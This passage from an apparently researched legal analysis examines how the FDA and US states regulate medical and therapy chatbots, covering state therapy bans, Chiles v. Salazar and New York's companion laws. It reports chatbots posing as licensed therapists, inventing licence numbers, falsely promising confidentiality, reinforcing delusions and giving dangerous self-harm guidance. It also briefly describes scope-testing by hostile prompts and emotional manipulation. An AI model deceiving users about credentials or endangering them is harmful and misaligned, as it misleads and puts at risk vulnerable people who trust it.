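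*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of language model answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. A maker that relies on disclaimers to show that it does not intend medical use may have to point to its website or terms of use, because users rarely see a disclaimer in the conversation.

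*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used ordinary sources such as internet searches. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reported that the models assessed the scenarios accurately on their own, but people who used them made no better decisions than the control group. These models are also old, but a test of the model alone would miss this gap between its accuracy and its users' decisions.

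Weissman and colleagues proposed two ways to regulate such models. Developers could find better methods of confining a model to an approved use, or the FDA could create a new authorisation for "generalized" decision support. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute, Weissman said the new authorisation would probably be easier, but that no one yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

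### The FDA's advisory committee

On November 6, 2025, the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health, at the meeting where Guerrieri presented the three example apps. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by saying the meeting would focus only on devices intended for mental health conditions, not on "broadly available generative AI tools".

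In its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the FDA wrote that foundation models "may not themselves be medical devices" even when devices rely on them. It also conceded that users can struggle to tell which products fall under its authority. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI.

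The committee therefore discussed an imaginary product, described in FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). In the example, a patient with major depressive disorder is often tearful because of growing stress, and has refused therapy but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that uses a large language model to mimic conversation with a human therapist. The product is a stand-alone treatment for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

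Committee members thought such a device could give people earlier access to care, especially in rural areas. They worried that it could miss signs of self-harm, give unsafe or invented advice, change as its maker updated the model, or encourage dependence. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They said clinical trials should compare the device with something better than a waiting list, measure both patients' symptoms and how well they function, and count how often the device misses a safety problem. They also said the label should warn against overuse and make clear that the therapist is not human.

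The FDA then asked about riskier versions:

- **Sold without a prescription to people with a diagnosis of depression.** The committee would consider this only for mild cases, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable way to verify the diagnosis.
- **Diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician.** Members considered the risk substantially greater, because current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidality.
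- **Diagnosing and treating several conditions related to sadness.** They rated this the riskiest version and wanted a very high standard of evidence.

Members were also strongly uncomfortable with unsupervised use by anyone aged 21 or younger.

The last version of the hypothetical product is for someone who feels sad, has no diagnosis and has not seen a clinician. Some people already use general assistants this way, but only the hypothetical product would need FDA review, because its maker claims that it treats such people.

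Several members of the public objected to this gap. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study language models, presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance on self-harm. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that wellness and treatment overlap too much for the FDA's distinction to work, because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis.

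A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, defended the current policy. Asked how the company separates wellness from medical use, the psychologist cited repeated disclosures that Ash cannot diagnose and that users must combine it with professional care. Such disclosures may have limited effect. In a separate exchange about reminding users that a chatbot is not human, committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems.

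### Woebot and the cost of a medical claim

Companies that claim their products treat depression have to meet the FDA's standards of evidence, which can be expensive. The company behind Woebot, a purpose-built mental health chatbot, shut down the app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. She also said that AI was moving faster than the agency could work out how to regulate it.

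This is the founder's account, and competition from free general assistants may have contributed. But the contrast is awkward for a system that regulates by intended use. Woebot mainly used replies its staff had written in advance, which the company could check before any user saw them. Someone who switched from Woebot to ChatGPT moved to a product with far less predictable answers and no prospect of FDA review.

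Other purpose-built systems may do better. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy conversations written by experts, had improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. He wanted the FDA to support such systems and warned against approving them only for prescription use or for one diagnosis at a time. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association, speaking at the same meeting, saw no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment.

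For now, many companies avoid the question. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on FDA rules, told the trade publication MedTech Dive in 2026 that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies were building administrative tools and similar products while they waited for clearer rules. A company that builds scheduling software instead of a therapy bot has changed what its product does, so this is not always a way of evading a legal definition.

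### Is ChatGPT Health already a medical device?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI offers the product for tasks such as understanding test results and preparing for appointments. OpenAI says on the launch page that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published in May 2026, that this disclaimer doesn't keep the product outside device law. Their argument has three steps:

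1. A product with several functions is subject to FDA authority if even one of them is a device function.
2. The maker's statements do not settle the intended use, since the FDA can also consider design and known use.
3. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health. If it does not stop them from using ChatGPT Health to diagnose a lingering cough, that omission is part of the design and therefore evidence of intent.

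The third step is the most doubtful. A maker can expect a use without intending it, and if missing guardrails proved intent, a search engine might also be a medical device. OpenAI can point to an explicit disclaimer and a list of mostly educational functions. Weissman and colleagues, who favour new regulation, wrote that the FDA does not regulate most language models because their makers disclaim medical use. The agency's conduct supports this reading, since Bhatt excluded broadly available tools from the committee's discussion. MedTech Dive also described commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's current purview.

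Martin and Peile have a good answer to the comparison with a search engine. A medical website shows every reader the same page, while ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to a person's own records. Weissman and colleagues note that the FDA has previously treated decision support for patients and caregivers as a device, usually one subject to regulation. The case for device regulation is therefore fairly strong for a specific function, such as diagnosing an illness from someone's blood test, but much weaker for ChatGPT as a whole.

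Martin and Peile also conclude that the FDA "should be obligated" to act. Current law does not seem to require this, because the agency can choose not to enforce its rules even for products that are devices. If it did enforce them, OpenAI would have to provide a lot of evidence that it meets them. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on AI and patient information, says that existing language models probably do not meet the requirements for medical devices.

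Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulators should treat language models with therapy-like functions as medical devices. The model's behaviour would then trigger regulation. This would close the gap that Woebot's former users can fall into, but it could also cover any general assistant that responds to a distressed user as a therapist might. The argument would be harder to make in the EU, where the legal definition of intended purpose relies on the manufacturer's own materials.

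### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA set out its most detailed thinking so far in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency states on the paper's web page that it "does not represent draft or final guidance" and does not propose any change in policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

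The FDA starts from the view that older testing methods may not suit generative AI. Evaluators traditionally test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

#### Two measures of risk

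The FDA suggests rating each function on two axes: how directive or autonomous it is, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the four levels of the first axis: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, gives several of the agency's examples in its detailed account, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

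| What the function does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain; how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. If a chatbot tells someone to double their insulin dose, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the instruction less directive. The FDA may also rate the consequences of a function as more serious when it is for patients rather than clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Reviewers would assess whole, realistic conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can gradually turn into instructions.

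This approach to disclaimers is stricter than the one the FDA takes to wellness products, but it applies only to devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not explain which generative AI functions are devices. A disclaimer might therefore help keep a general assistant out of device law, but it would do little for a company whose chatbot is already a device. Covington adds that the FDA's paper does not connect the two axes to the existing risk classes.

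The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, wants to keep the boundary where it is. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supported the two axes but asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition.

#### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA's proposed evaluation method borrows from how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standardised tests of its safety, clinical knowledge and reliability. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device on real cases without showing its output to the people providing care. The highest-risk devices might need a prospective clinical study, but others might not.

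One of the ten proposed test areas is whether a device stays within its scope. Testers would try to draw it outside its approved purpose through hostile prompts, emotional manipulation or long conversations that slowly change the subject. A device could also fail by refusing too much. Weissman and colleagues ran a similar test, and their results suggest that a written instruction alone may not be enough to pass. The test depends on the maker having defined a purpose. It would work for a chatbot that treats insomnia, but it is hard to see what would count as out of scope for ChatGPT.

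The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which has an obvious commercial interest in this, strongly supports it. At the 2025 committee meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had warned that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring after sale may require new legal authority, while the tests before sale seem to fit existing processes. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

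#### A voluntary file on the foundation model

Many medical chatbots will run on foundation models from other companies, which may not want to share details with every customer. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which a developer such as OpenAI could give the agency confidential information about a model's architecture, training data, known failures in health care and plans for updates. A device maker could then refer to the file, with the developer's permission, when applying for authorisation.

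The FDA would still evaluate the finished product, and the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that device makers "would remain responsible for independently demonstrating safety and effectiveness". Regulators would get some information about the underlying model without regulating it because of its general power. But developers may have little reason to take part, and the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose".

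### What the FDA has cleared so far

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI device. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But after the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device.

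FDA did clear UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Innolitics dates the decision to December 23, 2025. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" that communicates with patients and software that calculates insulin instructions from rules set by a health professional, but it does not mention a language model. Any later changes must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator.

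The two statements are probably compatible. UpDoc seems to have clearance for a product in which a language model handles the conversation and a conventional calculator performs the medical function that the FDA reviewed. The clearance is therefore not a precedent for a chatbot that decides on treatment itself, and it has no bearing on general assistants.

The FDA has also admitted some generative AI products to a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Limbic's product is much closer to the committee's imaginary therapist than UpDoc is, but being in the pilot does not mean the FDA has cleared it.

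RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the FDA had received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper. According to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, the agency was still planning its policy in early November. It does not appear to have issued any guidance on generative AI devices since, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's device centre lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among its plans for the current fiscal year. That guidance could help developers of future therapy bots like Woebot work out what they have to prove, but it would probably not apply to ChatGPT.

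## Laws on AI therapy in Illinois, Nevada and Utah

US states license therapists, and in 2025 three of them wrote rules for AI that does a therapist's work. Illinois bans therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Nevada bans AI systems programmed specifically to provide professional mental health care, as well as claims that an AI system can provide it. Utah permits mental health chatbots but sets rules on disclosure, privacy and advertising.

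| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Public Act 104-0054 (HB 1806) | AB 406 | HB 452 |
| In force since | August 1, 2025 | July 1, 2025 | May 7, 2025 |
| Trigger | Providing, advertising or offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Claiming that an AI system can give professional care, or programming it specifically to do so | Therapist-like conversation, plus a claim or reasonable belief that the system can help with mental health conditions |
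| Main exemption | Self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy | Statements about self-help products that do not purport to be professional care | Products that only give scripted output or only connect users with human therapists |
| Maximum fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |

### Illinois: therapy without a licensed professional

Section 20(a) of Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars any "individual, corporation, or entity" from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy or psychotherapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", but it applies equally to an unlicensed person who sees clients in an office.

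The ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a company can't comply just by deleting the word "therapy" from its website. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" makes this definition much broader than the federal definition of a medical device. The app with daily motivational tips, which the FDA has no authority to review, could arguably count as therapy in Illinois.

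Section 35 of the Illinois Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and any publicly available self-help or educational material that does "not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, the blogger levon003 concluded that chatbots for spiritual support remain legal. That seems doubtful, because the Act defines religious counselling as something clergy and other religious leaders provide. Peer support must likewise come from people who have lived with a mental health condition or recovered from substance use. The self-help exemption is more useful to AI companies, and levon003 expected that some might reposition their therapy products as interactive self-help tools.

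### Does the Illinois ban cover a general assistant?

Suppose someone in Chicago tells ChatGPT that their partner has left and that they can't stop crying. ChatGPT comforts them and suggests a breathing exercise. One could reasonably argue either way about whether OpenAI has provided therapy without a licence.

The definition supports coverage because it doesn't require a diagnosis, a fee or a clinic, and the reply could well improve the person's mental health. Legislators also exempted self-help materials that "do not purport" to be therapy, which suggests that the definition would otherwise cover some products that don't call themselves therapy. A chatbot that responds to one person's breakup is hard to describe as "materials" or an "educational resource". The Act's purpose clause also mentions protecting consumers from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". *Illinois follows Nevada,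 prohibiting certain uses of chatbots*, in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, interprets both states' laws as banning therapy from general-purpose models too.

The argument against coverage relies on the words "provided to", which describe a service's purpose, and OpenAI provides ChatGPT for any task. A broad reading of "improve" would also have the absurd result that Illinois yoga teachers need a therapist's licence, because yoga classes improve many people's mental health. A court would probably read "improve" alongside "diagnose" and "treat", to mean improvement through something like clinical care. Another reason not to read the Act too literally is that its definition of a licensed professional appears to exclude physicians, which on a strict reading would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy.

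The argument that the law does not cover ChatGPT is stronger when the chatbot gives an occasional comforting reply than when it plays a therapist for weeks at the user's request, sets treatment goals and assigns homework. That argument would hardly help an operator that builds a ready-made "therapist" character on a general model. In *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Rinehart (2025) called ChatGPT's position "a regulatory blind spot" and found little guidance in the law on meditation apps or mood journals either.

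### "Therapeutic communication"

The Act also defines "therapeutic communication", which includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress". ChatGPT did this in the example, but the term covers only interactions "in a clinical or professional setting", and section 20(a) doesn't use it.

Section 20(b) of the Illinois law limits how licensed professionals use AI. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, produce treatment plans without the professional's approval, or "detect emotions or mental states". They can use it for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they need the client's written consent to use it for tasks such as therapy notes when a session is recorded or transcribed.

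Legislators may have seen emotional support as part of therapy and meant section 20(a) to ban it too. Or, since they named emotional support elsewhere, they may have left it out of that section deliberately. The definition therefore does little to clarify whether the ban covers general assistants.

Section 20(b) of the Illinois Act bars therapists from offering clients a supervised chatbot between sessions, even with the clients' consent, although the same clients can open ChatGPT on their own phones. The Act has no exception for products that the FDA has authorised.

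### Nevada: claims and programming

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is mainly about what companies claim. An AI provider, meaning anyone who operates or provides an AI system, may not state or imply that:

- the system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care;
- users can obtain such care by talking to it; or
- the system, or any avatar or feature of it, is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor.

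The rule also covers claims in the chatbot's output, but only if the provider "knowingly" causes or programs it to make them. A company therefore has a defence if the output unexpectedly describes the chatbot as a psychologist, at least until someone reports the problem.

Nevada also prohibits companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would be professional mental health care if a person provided it, regardless of what the company claims about the system. A company that builds a therapy bot and calls it a diary still breaks this rule. The regulator would have to prove how the company designed the product, which is harder than proving how the company advertised it.

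The word "specifically" seems to leave out ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained for general use. Nevada's definition of care is also narrower than the Illinois one. It covers the kind of care that professionals typically provide to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illnesses and emotional or behavioural disorders. Comforting someone after a breakup probably falls outside it.

The self-help exemption covers advertisements and statements about self-help "materials, literature and other products" that don't purport to offer professional care. "Products" could include an app, which the Illinois exemption might not cover. But the exemption protects what a company says about the app, and does not clearly protect the app itself if the company programmed it to treat a disorder.

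Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Licensed mental health providers in the state can use AI only for administrative support.

### Utah: what a reasonable person would believe

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as a product that uses generative AI to hold conversations similar to those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. The definition also requires that the supplier represents, or "a reasonable person would believe", that the product can or will provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition.

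A disclaimer alone does not exclude a product from this definition, because a reasonable person might still believe the product can help. The test resembles an ability test, but it depends on what people would believe about a chatbot rather than on what it can do.

ChatGPT could meet both conditions. Its conversation with the person in the example resembles one with a therapist, and many reasonable people believe it can help someone manage anxiety. OpenAI could reply that a reasonable person would consider the whole product and see a general tool. Even so, Utah's wording covers general assistants more easily than Illinois's or Nevada's.

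The consequences for a supplier are much lighter. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user gains access, again after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell or share users' health information or messages, with exceptions for purposes such as running the service. It must label advertisements in the chat and may not use people's messages to target advertising.

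These limits would burden a general assistant more. Utah defines "user input" as any content that someone in the state gives a mental health chatbot. If ChatGPT counted as a mental health chatbot, OpenAI could not use a request for a lasagne recipe to choose an advertisement for cookware. That would extend the rule beyond the mental health disclosures the legislature wrote it to protect.

Utah's AI office met with interested parties before the state passed its law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, an agreement over a mental health chatbot for students, made under a programme that relaxes rules for trials, also helped shape the law. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) sets requirements for suppliers' written policies. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, noted that a supplier that files a safety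 policy gains an affirmative defence, which can defeat a legal claim. Illinois has no similar provision for suppliers.

### The states that followed

Moen, writing on the website of the app Veisund, counted six states with laws aimed at AI therapy in October 2026. Rhode Island and Vermont had followed Illinois, and Tennessee had adopted a claims rule like Nevada's. None of the new laws listed copied Utah's, although the Pennsylvania and Louisiana bills described earlier share its reasonable-belief test.

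Rhode Island's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) took effect on June 22, 2026. Moen describes its structure as almost a word-for-word copy of the Illinois law.

Vermont's ban took effect the same month. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules* reports that a corporation or entity may not "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" AI-only mental health services. The stated purpose of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is to ensure that these services are delivered by professionals "and not independently by artificial intelligence systems". According to VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care?* (2026), Lynn Currier of the state's social workers' association, who supported the ban, wanted to stop bots from providing therapy "explicitly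 or implicitly" and described the risks of platforms marketed as wellness products.

Tennessee's law is a single sentence, in force since July 1, 2026. It forbids anyone to claim, in an advertisement or elsewhere, that AI software "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". Unlike Nevada, Tennessee has no separate rule on how the software is programmed, so a company could probably keep selling a therapy bot there by calling it a wellness coach.

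Other counts are higher. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) adds Delaware and Maine. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Maine and Colorado but not Utah. The counts differ partly because people define a ban differently. Tennessee prohibits only claims about professional status, and Colorado restricts such claims as part of a broader chatbot law.

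California nearly joined them. Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, described a bill by state senator Steve Padilla that would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. The governor vetoed the bill.

### Ash, Earkick and enforcement

The Illinois law had an effect within days. Slingshot AI had marketed its app Ash as "the first AI designed for therapy". By mid-August 2025, the company was blocking users in Illinois and telling them it had "decided not to operate in Illinois" while the state worked out its policy, Rinehart reported. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) noted that the law did not ban wellness apps such as the meditation guide Calm.

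Slingshot later asked Illinois users to email their legislators. In its new message, the company complained that the law had left "unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate free to cause harm", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday from September 2025. Slingshot had an obvious interest in saying so, but ChatGPT and other general assistants remained available, so someone in Illinois who had wanted to use Ash could turn to a product that was not designed for therapy.

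Slingshot has since published a study of 300 participants, conducted with researchers from New York University. Users reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). The study is limited evidence because Slingshot helped run it on its own product, but even much better evidence would not satisfy the Illinois law, which makes no exception for effective products. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Ash had returned to Illinois.

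Earkick, a mental health chatbot in the form of a cartoon panda, remained available in Illinois, but in September 2025 its website changed the panda's description from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told the AP that the company had at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it to appear in searches after users wrote it in reviews. She called the Illinois law "very muddy" and said that Earkick does not diagnose anyone.

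Earkick seems to be trying to avoid the laws' definitions, since the AP described a new label but no change in the conversations. The new label might well be enough in Tennessee. In Illinois, a regulator could still argue that Earkick provides a service to improve mental health, and in Nevada the outcome would depend on how the company programmed its panda chatbot.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can investigate any suspected violation, but it can impose a fine only after a hearing (IDFPR, 2025). By early December 2026 there were no public reports of a fine or a court case under the Act. The department may have had few obvious targets, because companies that openly sold AI therapy could leave the state or describe their products differently.

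The clearest enforcement action came from Pennsylvania, which is not on any of these lists of states with AI therapy laws. In May 2026 the state sued Character.AI over characters that claimed to hold medical licences. A reporter then tried five other companion and role-playing sites, and characters on all five gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The reporter sometimes had to create the doctor character first, so the test does not measure how often users encounter such claims by accident.

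### Should therapy require a licence?

Supporters of these laws want therapy to come from qualified, accountable people. Mario Treto Jr., who heads IDFPR, told the AP that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, none of which AI can truly replicate at present. Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois bill, objected to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability" in the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*. Therapists who harm a client can lose their licence, and the law protects what clients tell their therapists. Users can still sue a chatbot company, but no licensing board can stop its chatbot from being used by more people.

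Supporters also point to deception. The Consumer Federation of America described bots that impersonated licensed therapists, invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers said in *AI regulation in Nevada* that platforms were offering "therapy" without credentials or oversight. Such deception is a strong argument for banning false claims, as Nevada and Tennessee do, but a weaker one for banning an app whose maker openly says that it is software.

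The main argument against a licence requirement is access to care. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association cited a national shortage of providers, high costs and uneven access even for people with insurance. Wright thought chatbots grounded in science, with expert input and human monitoring, could help people before they reach a crisis, but saw no such products on the market. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warned that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment.

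Users' symptoms improved in the Therabot trial, which gives this argument some support. However, the trial did not show that a chatbot is safe without supervision, since a person monitored every interaction and stepped in when a reply was harmful or contradicted the evidence. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory leads the research, urged much greater caution across the field but objected that Illinois gives developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective.

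Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills on behalf of social workers, rejected the argument that a shortage of therapists justifies offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts, calling it "such a privileged position". This objection is convincing when the alternative is a human therapist, but less so for people who would otherwise get no help or would use ChatGPT.

Critics also suspect that the laws protect therapists from competition. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) announced that the Illinois Act would protect patients "while also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Rinehart saw this as mixing safety with economic protectionism. The concern for jobs doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but a law aimed only at safety would probably give companies a way to show that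 their products are safe.

### *Chiles v. Salazar* and therapy as speech

Talk therapy consists of speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered how far a state can control what a therapist says. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a 2019 law that barred counsellors from trying to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of clients under 18. Chiles used only conversation, without drugs or physical methods.

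The lower courts had treated the law as regulating professional conduct, so Colorado only had to show that the law was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed 8–1 and sent the case back. Justice Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it "treatment". The law, as applied to Chiles's conversations, also let a counsellor help a client accept their identity but not change it, and governments must nearly always avoid discriminating by viewpoint in this way.

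The case concerned a human counselor's speech, and the Court did not consider whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output in the same way. But Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect laws well beyond conversion therapy and make it harder for states to defend restrictions as rules for professional speech.

Utah's disclosure rule seems the safest of the three approaches. The Court repeated that judges usually apply a less demanding test when a law requires businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, and "this is an AI" is such a fact. Nevada and Tennessee can defend their bans on claims as measures against fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't generally protect. That defence would weaken if a company had good evidence that its chatbot could provide effective care, because the banned claim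 might then be true.

Illinois restricts therapy itself, so its position is more difficult. The Act is neutral between viewpoints because it bars unlicensed providers from offering therapy of any kind. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints "would raise a different and more difficult question", and suggested that courts might review such health care laws less strictly. The majority observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a person's qualifications, which is what Illinois regulates.

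Other parts of the majority opinion could help a company that challenged Illinois's law. The Court stated as a general rule that a law based on the content of speech must be "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", a test that few laws pass. It also found little history of licensing counsellors, noting that the first such state bill apparently dates only from 1976. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have given states much more freedom to regulate treatment that consists of speech.

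*Chiles* may also affect how courts interpret the word "improve". Judges often prefer a reading of a law that avoids a constitutional problem. If the Act banned every unlicensed service that improves someone's mental health, Illinois would be restricting much ordinary supportive conversation. *Chiles* therefore gives courts another reason to limit the Act to services that resemble clinical care, which would probably leave ChatGPT's reply to the person in Chicago outside the ban.

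## New York's two companion laws

New York has two laws on companion chatbots. Article 47 of the General Business Law took effect on November 5, 2025, and defines an "AI companion" narrowly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the other law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. It leaves Article 47 in force and adds Article 48, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers almost any chatbot that runs on generative AI, including ChatGPT.

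### The 2025 definition

Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". The system must do this by:

- "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions and user preferences", to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged;
- "asking unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
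- "sustaining an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user".

The relationship can be romantic or platonic. The definition excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service or internal purposes. It also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

Article 47 imposes fairly light duties. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, operators must tell users at the start of each interaction, and at least every three hours in a long session, that they are not talking to a human. They must also detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, as Pluribus News reported when Hochul signed the law as part of the 2025 state budget. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that these duties apply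 to users of all ages. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

### How a companion app could leave the 2025 law

The word "and" comes before the last item, so a system apparently has to do all three things to count as an AI companion. An operator could therefore avoid the law by removing one of them from its product.

Suppose an app offers a virtual boyfriend that remembers everything the user tells it, discusses the user's life for hours, and begins each evening by asking, "Were you lonely today?" This app meets the whole definition. If the company then instructs the model never to ask about the user's feelings unless the user mentions them first, the app no longer asks unprompted emotional questions, so on a literal reading it is not an AI companion. The company no longer has to remind users that the boyfriend is software or refer them to a crisis line. Yet the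 boyfriend still remembers the user's birthday and declares its love every night, and someone who depends on it is at much the same risk as before.

The attorney general could argue that if a user types "bad day" and the AI boyfriend asks whether they feel worthless, that question goes beyond a direct response. Language models also don't follow instructions perfectly, so the app would probably still ask a few such questions. The company could answer that it had designed the app not to ask them, and the definition is about what a system is designed to do. It could also replace the questions with statements such as "I worried about you all day", which invites the same conversation. A court might treat the three items as a description of how companions typically work, but "and" ordinarily means that all three are required.

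Removing the app's memory might have the same effect, though users would be more likely to notice.

ChatGPT probably falls outside Article 47, even though it can remember users and discuss their personal lives, and may sometimes ask how they feel. OpenAI can say that it designed ChatGPT as a general tool, not to simulate a relationship. It might also rely on the exclusion for tools that are primarily for efficiency or research, although whether that describes a product offered for any task would be open to dispute.

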